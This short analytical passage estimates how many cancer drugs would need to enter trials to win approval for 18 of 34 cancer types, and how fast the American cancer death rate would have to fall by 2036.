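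Curing most types of cancer would take many drugs. The global estimates cover 34 types, so a majority is 18. To end up with one approved drug for each of those 18, companies would have to start trials of about 340 drugs at today's approval rate of 5.3%, or about 190 at the 9.4% that better phase 1 results would bring. Companies already have well over a thousand cancer drugs in trials, so those numbers are not absurd. But curing a cancer is far harder than getting a drug approved, and all 18 drugs would have to do it on nearly the fastest schedule.

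If the American cancer death rate kept falling by 1.5% a year until the end of 2032, when the drugs would arrive on the optimistic schedule, it would then have to fall by 14% a year for four years to reach half its 2026 level. Treatments already in trials could make this easier, and the lung cancer vaccines are among the few that might help large numbers of people by then.
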